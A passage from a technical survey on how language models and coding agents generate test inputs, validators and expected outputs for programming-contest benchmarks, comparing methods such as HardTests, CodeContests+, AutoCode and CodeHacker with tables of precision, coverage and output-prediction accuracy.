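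Aimed inputs may take more than one attempt to get right, as another example from the prompt shows. The task is to delete pairs of identical neighboring letters from a string until none are left. A slow solution rescans the whole string after each round of deletions. A first attempt might be a string of ready-made pairs, such as "aabbcc", but a solution that deletes every pair it meets will finish in one round. If the second half of the string mirrors the first, as in "abccba", the solution can delete only the middle pair in each round. With 100,000 letters, the slow solution needs 50,000 rounds and reads about 2.5 billion letters.

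Models sometimes fail to build such inputs. Luo and colleagues found that some generators built inputs too large for the computer's memory, and others produced graphs without a required path. In HardTests, He and colleagues got no valid inputs for 3.7% of the 32,500 problems they attempted.

### What each kind of input adds

He and colleagues measured what each kind of input contributes by scoring programs with the direct inputs alone, then adding the inputs by range or category, and finally the aimed ones. They tested ten programs per problem from each of three models on 1,253 problems, and ten human submissions for each of 800 problems. They used official tests or verdicts from the contest sites to determine which programs were correct.

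They report *precision*, the share of correct programs among those that pass, and *recall*, the true positive rate. Precision is 100% minus the "false positive rate" that the AlphaCode researchers used. Each cell in the table gives precision, then recall, both averaged over four difficulty levels.

| Who wrote the programs | Direct inputs only | With range or category inputs | With aimed inputs too |
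|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.4%, 92.3% | 64.7%, 92.0% | 79.2%, 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53.1%, 97.2% | 73.2%, 96.1% | 81.5%, 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 80.9%, 97.7% | 91.2%, 96.9% | 93.2%, 96.5% |
| People | 62.7%, 94.2% | 76.8%, 93.2% | 79.1%, 93.0% |

The figures can be compared only within a row, because the rows differ in their share of wrong programs. In each row, the range and category inputs raise precision by 10 to 22 points. The aimed inputs add 14.5 points for the smallest model's programs, mostly at one level of difficulty, but only about 2 for programs by GPT-4o and by people.

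Each step adds more tests as well as a new kind of test, so some of the gain may come from quantity alone. The extra tests also reject a few more correct programs. He et al. put this loss at no more than 1%, but average recall in their table falls by 0.6 to 1.9 points.

*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines three kinds of test generator and measures the effect of removing each one. The first lists all very small inputs, the second makes random and extreme inputs, and the third builds inputs that slow programs cannot finish in time. On 720 recent Codeforces problems, the full set of tests accepted 1.3% of the wrong programs. This rose to 1.7% without the small inputs, 1.6% without the random and extreme ones, and 1.4% without the slow cases. These differences are slight, since each figure has a margin of error of about 0.2 points. The three kinds overlap so much that any two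 reject most of the wrong programs the third would reject.

Luo and colleagues compared whole methods and found much larger differences. Tests that GPT-4o wrote directly rejected 29% of a set of difficult wrong programs, while tests from generators it wrote for random and boundary cases rejected 58%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 24% and 62%. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of generators, because in the direct method the models also had to state the expected outputs. Luo and colleagues discarded every test that a correct program failed, which left only 42% of GPT-4o's directly written tests.

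Writing more tests did not make up for a weaker method. Luo and colleagues increased the number of tests up to fivefold. Doubling it brought the largest gain, and results had mostly levelled off by the end. The ranking of the methods almost never changed as tests were added.

### Measuring breadth and aim

Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, built TestCase-Eval, a benchmark for how well language models propose test inputs. It has 500 Codeforces problems from 2024, each with 200 wrong programs that contestants submitted, and it measures two abilities separately.

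For *fault coverage*, the model sees only the problem statement and writes *N* inputs. If *F*(*t*) is the set of wrong programs that input *t* exposes, the score is

$$\text{Cov@}N = \frac{\left|F(t_1) \cup F(t_2) \cup \dots \cup F(t_N)\right|}{\left|F_{\text{total}}\right|}$$

Each program counts once in the union, however many inputs expose it. If two inputs each expose 60 of the 200 programs, and 50 of those programs are exposed by both, the inputs together expose 70 programs and the score is 35%.

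For *fault exposure*, the model is given one wrong program and must propose a single input that makes it fail. The table gives some of the results. The human figures come from two experienced contestants who worked on 20 of the problems.

| | Coverage, 1 input | Coverage, 5 inputs | Coverage, 20 inputs | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.2% | 85.7% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 82.3% | 95.7% | 43.8% |
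| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 67.5% | 80.0% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.4% | 60.3% | 73.5% | 31.7% |

Qwen3-32B, the best model in the study, nearly matched the experts when it could spread 20 inputs across multiple programs. Given one program and one attempt, it did less than half as well as the experts. It broke 52% of the programs that gave wrong answers but only 21% of those that were too slow. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

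High coverage can also come from catching the same easy mistakes many times. Luo and colleagues therefore chose their wrong programs for variety. They recorded each program's results on the official tests as a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each failure, then chose linearly independent rows that overlapped as little as possible. This kept many copies of one common mistake from dominating the score. On 100 problems, the tests from one generator method rejected nearly all the wrong programs in the full collection but only a little over half of the selected ones. Random samples of the collection gave almost the same inflated scores as the full collection.

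### Attacking one flawed program

Fault exposure imitates Codeforces contests, where participants "hack" each other's solutions by finding inputs that break them. HardTests bases its targeted inputs on flaws that the model imagines. CodeHacker, built by Shi and colleagues, instead targets actual programs that passed a benchmark's tests but failed the contest site's own tests.

The model reads the program and guesses its weakness. It can check the guess by running the program on a tiny input, such as a graph of two unconnected points, or by calculating whether some value will grow too large to store. It then writes the attacking input, or C++ code that generates it if the input must be large. If the attack fails, the model gets the result and can try again, up to five times. An attack counts only if the input is legal and the reference solution handles it correctly.

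Some attacks need inputs built with mathematics, which random testing is unlikely to produce. For example, a program may compare long strings by their *hashes*, numbers calculated from the text, and treat strings with equal hashes as equal. With a billion possible hashes, the hashes of two random strings match about once in a billion tries. But 40,000 random strings form about 800 million pairs, so at least one match is more likely than not. CodeHacker searches for such a pair and puts it in the input. Only about 0.4% of the programs relied on hashes that it could attack this way, but it broke all of them.

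DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of the target programs, GPT-5-Mini 51.4% and Qwen3-32B 23.6%. DeepSeek's rate fell to 23.8% when its step-by-step reasoning was switched off. Removing the chance to revise failed attacks lowered GPT-5-Mini's rate to 46.6%, a larger drop than removing any other part of the system caused. These rates cannot be compared with TestCase-Eval's because the target programs were different and the model had several attempts.

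Shi and colleagues added the successful attacks to the tests of CodeContests+, a version of CodeContests with model-written generators. For 1,000 problems with a single correct output, the share of wrong programs rejected rose from 85.7% to 96.3%, while the share of correct programs accepted fell by less than 0.2 points. The attacks targeted wrong programs from the same dataset, so the gain would probably be smaller for programs that CodeHacker had never seen. When Shi and colleagues scored five models' solutions with the new tests, pass@1 fell by 1.7 to 3.5 points.

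### Coding agents

A benchmark builder usually needs tests before there are any wrong programs to try them on. In the method Xie and colleagues tested in August 2026, a coding agent receives the problem statement and one reference solution and must produce 50 inputs meant to catch any subtly wrong program. The agent can write inputs directly, write programs that generate them, run the reference solution on them and revise whatever doesn't work, in any order. In the full version of the method, it can also draft wrong solutions and look for inputs that make them fail.

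Xie and colleagues used 41 Codeforces problems from March to June 2026 for their main comparison. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, whose training data ended in January 2026, so the model could not have memorized the problems. The researchers collected 1,964 attempts at the problems by various models. Of these, 596 compiled and passed the sample tests in the problem statements, but 63 of those proved to be wrong. For this experiment, the agent could not draft wrong solutions of its own, and it never saw the 63 wrong attempts.

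They compared the agent with their own reproductions of earlier methods, using the same model wherever a method needed one. The table shows the average share of the 63 wrong programs that each method caught when different numbers of its inputs were chosen at random.

| Method | 1 input | 5 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 0.223 | 0.570 | 0.853 | 0.952 |
| CodeContests+ (generator program) | 0.205 | 0.531 | 0.725 | 0.809 |
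| EvalPlus style (seeds and mutation) | 0.123 | 0.377 | 0.625 | 0.711 |
| CodeContests (mutation of samples) | 0.075 | 0.246 | 0.403 | 0.505 |
| Simple random generator | 0.175 | 0.265 | 0.377 | 0.453 |

With 50 inputs, the agent caught 60 of the 63 programs and CodeContests+ caught about 51. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.028 to 0.331, or about 2 to 21 programs. With 20 inputs, the interval is −0.011 to 0.351, which includes zero, so the agent's lead could be due to chance.

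The 63 programs are those that at least one method caught. The count excludes mistakes that every method missed, so the table ranks the methods but does not show what share of all mistakes they would find. Selecting the programs this way does not seem to have favored the agent, since other methods also caught every program it caught.

The methods had equal numbers of inputs but used unequal resources. The agent used about 27,000 tokens and nearly eight minutes per problem, over 30 turns, while CodeContests+ used one request to the model, with up to two retries. Some of the older methods were also at a disadvantage. EvalPlus normally works with typed inputs, such as numbers, strings and lists, but contest programs read plain text, so the reproduction relied on guesses about the types.

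In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues tested whether the same model does better when it works as an agent. They gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the same information, checklist of input types and limit of 50 inputs in two settings. In one, it worked as an agent that could run code and revise its inputs. In the other, it had to answer in a single call. It could supply generator programs in both. On 19 problems with 62 wrong programs, the agent caught 90.3% of the wrong programs, while a single call caught 66.5% on average across four runs. The interval for the difference runs from 7.4 to 41.7 percentage points.

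A lack of large inputs does not explain why the single calls did worse, since between 41% and 55% of their legal inputs were of the maximum size, compared with 18% of the agent's. Part of the agent's advantage may come from having more chances to produce something new. When Xie and colleagues filled the 50 places with a mixture from all four single calls, the share caught rose to 0.790, which closed about half of the gap. The remaining difference could be due to chance.

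Results from a single run can also mislead. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, four runs of the CodeContests+ method caught 15.8%, 25.9%, 56.2% and 67.7% of the wrong programs. In some runs, every input from the generator the model wrote for a problem failed the model's own validity check, which left that problem with no tests.

Xie and colleagues also ran an agent on 24 problems from TestCase-Eval, where the wrong programs do not depend on what the compared methods found. The first random input achieved 65% of the coverage that all 20 reached, compared with 32% for the agent's first input. From the sixth input on, each new random input added 0.4 points of coverage, while each of the agent's added 2.6. The agent reached 83.8% with 20 inputs. This is not directly comparable with Qwen3-32B's 95.7% on all 500 problems, because Xie and colleagues chose the 24 to cover a wide range of difficulty.

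On older AtCoder problems, where the official tests are available, five agents caught nearly as many wrong programs as the human-made official suites. With at most 50 inputs per problem, the agents caught between 91.9% and 93.2% of 26,682 wrong programs, not counting those that were merely slow. The same number of random inputs caught 82.7%, and the official suites caught 93.6%. Up to 3.8% of an agent's inputs were illegal.

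## Checking that generated inputs are allowed

Most problem statements limit what a test input may contain. For example, a list may have at most 100,000 numbers, or two numbers may have to differ. An input that breaks such a rule makes a test unsound even if the expected output comes from running a reference solution. Benchmark builders filter out illegal inputs with handwritten rules or with validators, which are programs, often written by a model, that check each input.

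### One forbidden arrow

*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses topological sorting to illustrate the problem. The task is to order the nodes of a graph so that every arrow leads from an earlier node to a later one. With arrows from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4, the only answer is 1 2 3 4. Adding an arrow from 3 back to 2 creates a cycle, and no valid order exists because node 2 would have to come both before and after node 3. The problem statement therefore guarantees that the graph has no cycles, and a correct program may rely on this.

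The table shows what four correct programs would do with each graph.

| How the program works | Legal graph | Graph with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Prints a node once all nodes with arrows into it are printed, and stops when no such node is left | 1 2 3 4 | 1 |
| Follows the arrows as far as they lead, then lists the nodes in reverse order of finishing | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 |
| Like the first, but keeps searching until it has printed four nodes | 1 2 3 4 | Prints 1, then runs forever |
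| Like the first, but takes a node from its list of available nodes exactly four times | 1 2 3 4 | Crashes when the list is empty |

If the first program is the reference solution, the expected output is "1" and the other three programs fail. If the second is the reference, the expected output looks normal but breaks the rule that 3 comes before 2. The builder gets a warning only if the reference solution crashes or never finishes.

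Some illegal inputs do no harm. If the limit is 100 nodes and a graph has 101, nearly all correct programs will probably still give the same output.

### Correct student programs that failed

Alkafaween, Albluwi and Denny (2024), in *Automating Autograding*, observed the same effect in real programs. They had GPT-4 write tests for 26 exercises from an introductory C course and ran the instructors' solutions to get the expected outputs. They graded 26,787 student submissions with both GPT-4's tests and the instructors' tests, and reviewed every submission where the two gave different results.

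Illegal tests in two exercises caused nearly all of GPT-4's false rejections. In one exercise, students draw a path on a grid from a cell marked 1 to a cell marked 2. One test put both marks in the same cell, so the 2 overwrote the 1 and the path had no start. Of the 368 correct solutions, 363 failed this test. GPT-4's random tests for the same exercise always used two different cells, as the exercise requires.

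The other exercise was to replace the letters between two positions in a string. The problem statement guarantees that the positions are valid and in order, but GPT-4 wrote one test with a negative position and one with the positions reversed. Some of its random tests also overwrote the character that marks the end of a string in C. Together, these tests rejected 861 correct solutions.

A few correct solutions passed because they happened to handle the illegal input the same way as the instructor's solution. The paper's example is a function that receives two different numbers and prints "First" or "Second" to show which is larger. If both numbers are 7, one correct program prints "First", another prints "Second" and a third prints nothing.

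Overall, GPT-4's suites accepted 92.8% of the correct solutions and 0.2% of the wrong ones. The instructors' suites accepted every correct solution but also 14.6% of the wrong ones. Each set graded 95.1% of the submissions correctly, so accuracy alone would not show this difference.

These rates leave out 1,051 disagreements that the researchers attributed to unclear problem statements or to programs with unpredictable behavior. Most involved an exercise on finding a number in a grid. The problem statement does not say what to do if the number is missing, so it is debatable whether a grid without the number is a legal input. In 1,011 of the cases, only GPT-4's tests rejected the program. If all of those programs counted as correct, the true positive rate would fall to 87.6%.

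### Preconditions

For short functions, a person can write down which inputs are legal. The rules that Liu and colleagues wrote for 83 HumanEval+ problems are *preconditions*, which must hold before the function runs, and they take the form of Python assertions. An assertion stops the program if its condition is false. For problem 44, which asks for a number in another base, suitable assertions would be:

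```python
assert number >= 0
assert 2 <= base <= 9
```

If the base is 1, repeated division never shrinks the number, so the usual loop never ends. If the base is 0, the program crashes. For the number −8 in base 3, one program might return an empty string and another "-22".

EvalPlus uses these assertions to filter its altered inputs. Liu and colleagues suggest that the assertions could also go in the prompt for the model being tested, to supply details that a vague problem statement leaves out.

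### Validators and their blind spot

Writing preconditions by hand is impractical for CodeContests+, which has 11,690 problems. Wang and colleagues had language models do the work in a loop:

1. One model reads the statement, lists the rules for the input and writes a generator program, with about 20 commands for running it at different sizes and settings.
2. A second model reads the statement and writes a validator.
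3. The validator checks each generated input. If an input is illegal, the validator reports which rule it breaks and, where possible, on which line.
4. The first model receives the report and revises its generator. The loop repeats until every input passes.

A simple validator for the topological sort might look like this:

```python
def check(n, arrows):
    if not 1 <= n <= 100:
        return f"n is {n}, but must be from 1 to 100"
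    waiting = [0] * (n + 1)
    for a, b in arrows:
        if not (1 <= a <= n and 1 <= b <= n):
            return f"arrow {a} {b} uses a missing node"
        waiting[b] += 1
    ready = [v for v in range(1, n + 1) if waiting[v] == 0]
    removed = 0
    while ready:
        v = ready.pop()
        removed += 1
        for a, b in arrows:
            if a == v:
                waiting[b] -= 1
                if waiting[b] == 0:
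                    ready.append(b)
    if removed < n:
        return "the graph contains a cycle"
    return "legal"
```

A few lines of code can check the ranges, but in this case finding a cycle requires the same algorithm that solves the problem.

Validators can be wrong too, so Wang and colleagues ran each one on the example inputs in the problem statement. Those inputs are legal, so if a validator rejected one, the model had to fix the validator. This test cannot catch a validator that is too lenient. If the model had not noticed that cycles are forbidden, it would have left out the second half of the code above, and every example would still have passed. Wang and colleagues had no automatic way to catch an overlooked rule. The model that writes the generator may also miss the rule, since it works from the same statement.

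The paper prints one validator in full, and that validator is too lenient in two ways. It checks inputs for a problem about coloring maps whose countries are polygons. An input may contain at most 35 maps, but the validator never counts them. Countries must not overlap, but the validator checks only for borders that cross and for corners of one country strictly inside another. Two identical squares have neither, so it accepts them even though they overlap completely.

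Zhou and colleagues tested validators on illegal inputs as well. In AutoCode, a model writes 10 legal inputs and 30 that are illegal but would become legal after a small change. It also writes three validators, and the system keeps the one that classifies the most inputs correctly. Omitting this selection raised the false rejection rate from 1.2% to 1.3%, which is within the margin of error. Zhou and colleagues expect the selection to help weaker models more. But a model that has overlooked a rule may also fail to write an input that breaks it.

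In CodeHacker, Shi and colleagues had a model attack each validator by trying to get illegal inputs accepted and unusual legal ones, such as a graph with one node, rejected. A successful attack led to a repair. Experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly hard problems where the input rule is itself difficult to check. For example, a problem may require a graph to have a path that visits every node exactly once, and finding such a path in a large graph can take far too long.

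HardTests gave the model both the problem statement and the reference solution when asking it to write a validator. The code may reveal limits that the statement leaves vague.

*Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs two accepted solutions on each input instead of using a validator. It keeps the input only if both give the same output within the time and memory limits. This also removes some legal but troublesome inputs, such as those with several correct outputs. But two solutions can agree on an illegal input. For example, two programs that work like the first one in the topological sort table would both print "1" for the graph with a cycle.

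### The illegal tests in CodeContests

Wang and colleagues used their validators to check the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests. Only 67.1% passed.

To measure how much this mattered, they ran 1.72 million labelled contestant submissions on both the old and the new suites. The submissions covered 10,166 problems, each with at least ten correct and ten wrong programs. For more than 4,000 of these, the CodeContests suite passed at most 10% of the correct programs and rejected at least 90% of the wrong ones.

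Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to illegal inputs and to a lack of checkers, which are needed when a problem has more than one correct output. They do not say how many problems each cause affected, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. About a quarter of Codeforces problems have several correct outputs. If the same is true of the 10,166 problems, missing checkers can explain at most about 2,500 of the failures, which leaves 1,500 or more for illegal inputs.

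Results from Shi and colleagues support this explanation. They removed the illegal tests from CodeContests and used the rest to check programs for 1,000 problems with a single correct output, so neither cause applied. Of the correct programs, 98.96% passed.

Wang and colleagues called a problem usable if its test suite passed at least 90% of the correct programs and rejected at least 90% of the wrong ones. With an average of 98 tests per problem, CodeContests+ had almost twice as many usable problems as CodeContests, which averaged 101 tests. With only 25 tests per problem, it still had over 80% more usable problems than CodeContests. The gain comes from new generators and checkers as well as validators, so the comparison does not show how much of it is due to validators alone.

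Shi and colleagues later used their repaired validators to check four datasets' tests for 2,000 problems. TACO, which appears in the table, is another collection of coding problems.

| Dataset | How its builders made the inputs | Legal tests |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Altered existing inputs | 71.41% |
| TACO | Had a model write them directly | 81.84% |
| HardTests | Used direct inputs and generators, then validators | 97.32% |
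| CodeContests+ | Used generators and validators in a loop | 99.66% |

The two datasets that used validators have far fewer illegal tests. The remaining 0.34% in CodeContests+ are inputs that its own validators accepted.

Illegal inputs can also make a test suite look better at catching mistakes, because wrong programs fail on them too. When Shi and colleagues removed the illegal tests from CodeContests+ for 1,000 problems with several correct outputs, the true negative rate fell from 82.18% to 82.08%. The change was tiny because few of the tests were illegal.

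Estimates of how many correct programs CodeContests+ still rejects vary widely. Zhou and colleagues ran human submissions for 7,538 problems and found a false rejection rate of 46.3% for CodeContests, 31.6% for CodeContests+ and 14.1% for their own AutoCode. Shi and colleagues, who used only C++ programs and copied Codeforces' software setup, found a rate of under 5% for CodeContests+, even before they repaired its validators and checkers. Differences in how the two teams ran the programs may therefore explain part of the 31.6%.

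Better tests made only a small difference to training. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with 32 billion parameters, rewarding it for each program it wrote that passed its tests. The table shows the model's pass@1 on LiveCodeBench after training on each dataset.

| Problems | CodeContests | CodeContests+ | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.8% | 96.5% | 0.7 |
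| Medium | 78.6% | 81.2% | 2.6 |
| Hard | 32.9% | 34.0% | 1.1 |

Repeated training runs also give slightly different scores. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, estimated this variation at 1.1 points either way for another model of the same size. By that estimate, chance could plausibly explain a difference of up to about 1.6 points between two runs, and only the gain on medium problems is larger.

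### Why adding tests can backfire

Adding tests to a suite can only lower its false acceptance rate, but it can raise its false rejection rate. Suppose each test has an independent probability *q* of being illegal. The chance that a suite of *n* tests contains at least one illegal test is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

In CodeContests+, 0.34% of test inputs are still illegal. If these were spread independently across tests, a suite of 25 tests would have an 8% chance of containing at least one, and a suite of 98 would have a 28% chance. The real figures are probably lower, because illegal inputs tend to cluster in problems whose validator missed a rule.

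Adding tests can still be worth the risk if nearly all of them are legal. In CodeContests+, the number of usable problems rose as the average suite grew from 25 tests to 98, because the added tests caught more wrong programs and rejected few correct ones.

Chambon and colleagues measured both effects when they added tests to CodeContests problems. A model wrote the generator programs, and the expected outputs came from human solutions, at least two of which had to agree. In a random sample of 300 problems, 257 received new tests. The table shows the results before those tests were filtered.

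| | Original tests | With generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mean share of wrong programs accepted | 8.27% | 2.11% |
| Problems where over 5% of wrong programs pass | 81 | 27 |
| Mean share of correct programs accepted | 99.99% | 89.98% |

The false acceptance rate did not rise for any problem, but the share of correct programs that passed fell for 134 of the 257 problems. The median drop among these was 6.4 percentage points, and 20 problems dropped by more than 50 points. The share rose slightly for two problems, which should be impossible. Chambon and colleagues attribute this to programs that run close to the time limit, which can pass in one run and fail in the next.

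Some of the lost programs were in fact wrong. In one problem that the researchers examined by hand, the new tests caught 26 wrong programs and rejected three that had counted as correct, all of which had bugs. But in another problem, an illegal input made about half of the correct programs fail. In a third, the inputs were so large that only 12% of the correct programs still passed, and most of the others ran out of time.

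Wang and colleagues show another such program, which passed every official Codeforces test but printed 2 on one of their generated inputs, where the right answer was 3. The new test's rejection of this program counts as a false rejection even though the test is correct.

Chambon and colleagues therefore filtered both tests and problems. They removed generated tests on which more than 20% of the correct programs ran out of time or more than 40% failed in other ways, and they capped the number of tests removed per problem. They then dropped any problem whose remaining tests still rejected more than 25% of its correct programs. They avoided stricter limits because these might have left mostly problems whose original tests were already adequate.

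## How often language models state the wrong expected output

A test needs a correct expected output as well as a legal input. Language models can write both, but they make far more mistakes in outputs than in inputs. Small and older models often got more than half of the outputs wrong. The best models of 2026 do much better, but even one wrong output in a hundred makes most large suites unreliable.

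### Computing an answer in text

To state an expected output, a model has to find a method that solves the problem and then carry it out on the input, step by step, in text. Unless it has a tool such as an interpreter, it has to keep track of the variables itself. A mistake anywhere can change the answer, and the wrong answer usually looks as plausible as the right one.

One LeetCode problem asks for the length of the longest stretch of a string in which no letter occurs twice. For "dvdf" the answer is 3, because of "vdf". Huang, Qing and colleagues (2024), in *EffiBench*, a benchmark for the speed of generated code, print a solution that works like this:

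```python
def longest(text):
    stretch = set()
    start = best = 0
    for end, letter in enumerate(text):
        while letter in stretch:
            stretch.remove(text[start])
            start += 1
        stretch.add(letter)
        best = max(best, end - start + 1)
    return best
```

When a letter repeats, the program drops letters from the front of the stretch until the earlier copy is gone. Starting a new stretch at the repeated letter is simpler but can give the wrong answer. The table shows both methods on "dvdf".

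| Letter read | Stretch, correct method | Longest so far | Stretch, shortcut | Longest so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | d | 1 | d | 1 |
| v | dv | 2 | dv | 2 |
| d | vd | 2 | d | 2 |
| f | vdf | 3 | df | 2 |

The shortcut drops the "v" and ends with 2 instead of 3. On many other strings, such as "abcabcbb", both methods give the same answer. The inputs that best reveal a mistake can also be the ones on which a model is most likely to make it. A benchmark builder would want "dvdf" in the suite because it exposes programs that take the shortcut, but a model that reasons by the same shortcut will write 2 as the expected output.

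Suppose the suite contains "dvdf" with the answer 2, and its other tests are easy ones that both methods pass. If a model writes eight correct programs and two with the shortcut, only the two faulty ones pass. The model's pass@1 on this problem should be 80%, but it is measured as 20%. A wrong answer that neither method gives, such as 7, would be easier to notice, because no program would pass.

### Results from small and older models

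In 2024, Huang, Qing and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to write test cases for LeetCode problems, including the expected outputs, and ran the reference solutions on them. The reference solutions passed 5.9% and 8.2% of the tests from two versions of GPT-3.5, 13.7% of those from GPT-4 and 14.3% of those from GPT-4 Turbo. The failures include tests with bad inputs as well as tests with wrong expected outputs, and the figures do not show how many there were of each. The researchers stopped using expected outputs written by the models and had GPT-3.5 write generator programs that ran the reference solution instead.

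*Large Language Models as Test Case Generators* (Li and Yuan, 2024) found much higher accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo's tests were correct 84.6% of the time on HumanEval and 57.9% of the time on 39 hard LeetCode problems. Li and Yuan removed the examples from the problem statements so that models could not copy them, and kept up to five tests per problem. Difficulty cannot explain the gap between 57.9% and *EffiBench*'s 14.3%, because most of *EffiBench*'s problems are easy or medium. The two studies used different prompts, and Li and Yuan discarded tests with syntax errors before counting, so neither figure should be taken as a fixed property of the model.

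Most of the faulty tests in Li and Yuan's study ran normally but had an expected output that did not match the reference solution's. Li and Yuan then split the work between two model agents, one writing inputs and the other calculating outputs. On the hard LeetCode problems, this raised the number of correct tests from 113 to 120 out of 195. Letting the second agent run Python code while it calculated raised the number to 140, so most of the gain came from running code. Chang and Shirazi (2025), in *A Systematic Approach for Assessing Large Language Model's Test Case Generation Capability*, similarly found that GPT-4o and an older GPT model could identify the boundary values in simple conditions but had trouble with the arithmetic.

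In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, for complete tests and classified each faulty test by hand according to whether its input or its expected output was wrong. In a larger experiment, they gave several models the same 20 inputs per task, asked only for the outputs, and checked these against the reference solutions. The table combines the two experiments. Qwen-32B is an open model with 32 billion parameters, trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's answers. HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro are harder versions of HumanEval and MBPP, and TestEval and ULT are benchmarks for test writing.

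| Benchmark | Faulty tests with a wrong output, GPT-4.1-nano | Correct outputs, Qwen-32B | Correct outputs, GPT-4.1-nano | Correct outputs, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 88.9% | 45.6% | 72.4% | 79.9% |
| MBPP | 84.6% | 53.0% | 69.3% | 78.1% |
| HumanEval Pro | 91.4% | 22.0% | 52.5% | 63.1% |
| MBPP Pro | 82.9% | 34.9% | 54.5% | 65.7% |
| TestEval | 100% | 1.8% | 41.5% | 55.4% |
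| LiveCodeBench | 79.7% | 9.7% | 31.1% | 45.5% |
| ULT | 90.6% | 9.2% | 14.0% | 19.5% |

On every benchmark, at least about four in five of GPT-4.1-nano's faulty tests have the wrong expected output. That column may be based on few tests, since the HumanEval percentage could come from as few as nine faulty tests and the MBPP percentage from as few as thirteen. The accuracy columns are based on far more tests, but GPT-4.1-nano wrote the 20 inputs, so some may be invalid and have no correct output.

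Liang and colleagues reduced this problem in August 2026 by counting only inputs on which all the accepted programs they had for a task finished and gave the same output. They tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, the second with step-by-step reasoning turned off. On 114 Codeforces tasks from TestCase-Eval, the 7B model's expected output matched the accepted programs' output 27.79% of the time (95% confidence interval about 23% to 33%), and the 9B model's matched 50.12% of the time (about 44% to 56%).

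Each reply from these models contained at most three tests. Every test matched the accepted programs in only 2.53% of the 7B model's replies and 5.07% of the 9B model's. Those shares are lower partly because a reply also failed if any of its inputs was illegal. On the tasks that Liang and colleagues used while developing their method, the models matched the accepted programs more often, at 44.16% and 58.90%.

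In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026), Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni removed the checks from developers' tests for 36 real Java bugs and had GPT-4o-mini and StarCoder write new ones. The new checks passed on the corrected software 42% to 58% of the time, depending on how much code the models saw. Between a quarter and a half of the checks did not compile, so many of the failures were not caused by a wrong expected output. Dividing the pass rates by the compile rates suggests that 74% to 86% of the checks that compiled also passed.

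### Frontier models and longer computations

None of those figures describes a frontier model of 2026. *Nexus* used models from early 2025, Bodicoat and colleagues used even older ones, and Liang and colleagues chose small models that they could run themselves. More recent experiments show much higher accuracy, especially when the model reasons step by step before it answers.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) tests whether a model can predict a program's exact output from its source code and an input, without tools. It covers 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to hard contest problems. Each has one input that makes it run briefly and another that makes it run longer. The table shows the share of completed answers that were correct.

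| Model | Reasoning | Shorter runs | Longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 93.0% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 91.5% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 19.2% | 14.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | High | 87.2% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | High | 82.0% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Off | 12.2% | 13.0% |

Reasoning roughly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy and raised the other models' scores even more. This effect helps explain the low figures for Liang and colleagues' 9B model.

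One of the programs reads a string of zeros and ones and updates two counters and a running total at every digit. For 00110, it takes five steps and prints 9. For a string of 1,002 alternating digits, it takes 1,002 such steps and prints 251502. Contest suites often need inputs a hundred times longer than that. Longer inputs can also differ in other ways, such as the size of the numbers, so length may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

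This experiment is easier than writing a test in one respect, because the model is given a correct method, while a test writer who has only the problem statement must find one. But a test writer can choose a quicker method than the program's, or a simpler input. On some programs, the models almost always failed. For one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, the best setting got 6 of 60 final outputs right and the others got none.

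High scores on published inputs can also overstate a model's accuracy on new ones. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) took 684 short Python functions from CRUXEval, a benchmark for predicting outputs, and made ten new inputs for each. They used type-aware mutation, which EvalPlus uses to enlarge test suites, so benchmark builders need expected outputs for inputs like these. GPT-5.2 was right on 99.1% of the original inputs but only 79.6% of the new ones, while Gemini 3 Pro scored about 99% on both.

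GPT-5.2 may have seen the original answers in training. It also did worse on the new inputs than GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model that scored 96.6%. Spiess and colleagues left every model on its default settings, which may limit reasoning more for some models than for others, so the result may be due as much to settings as to ability.

Models did worse when a changed input made the program crash. GPT-5.2 named the right error in 14.8% of such cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 48.6% and GPT-5 Nano in 72.0%. The prompt asked for an output value, which may have encouraged the models to invent one. In a benchmark, an invented value would look like an ordinary expected output for an invalid input, whereas running a program would at least have produced an error message.

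*Debugging code world models* (2026) reports that Meta's Code World Model, which was trained on records of programs running, predicted 85.0% of CRUXEval's outputs correctly. Strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong predictions. In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that eight frontier models varied in accuracy between programs that do the same thing. The models also sometimes reached the right output after getting intermediate values wrong, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

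### Tests by frontier agents

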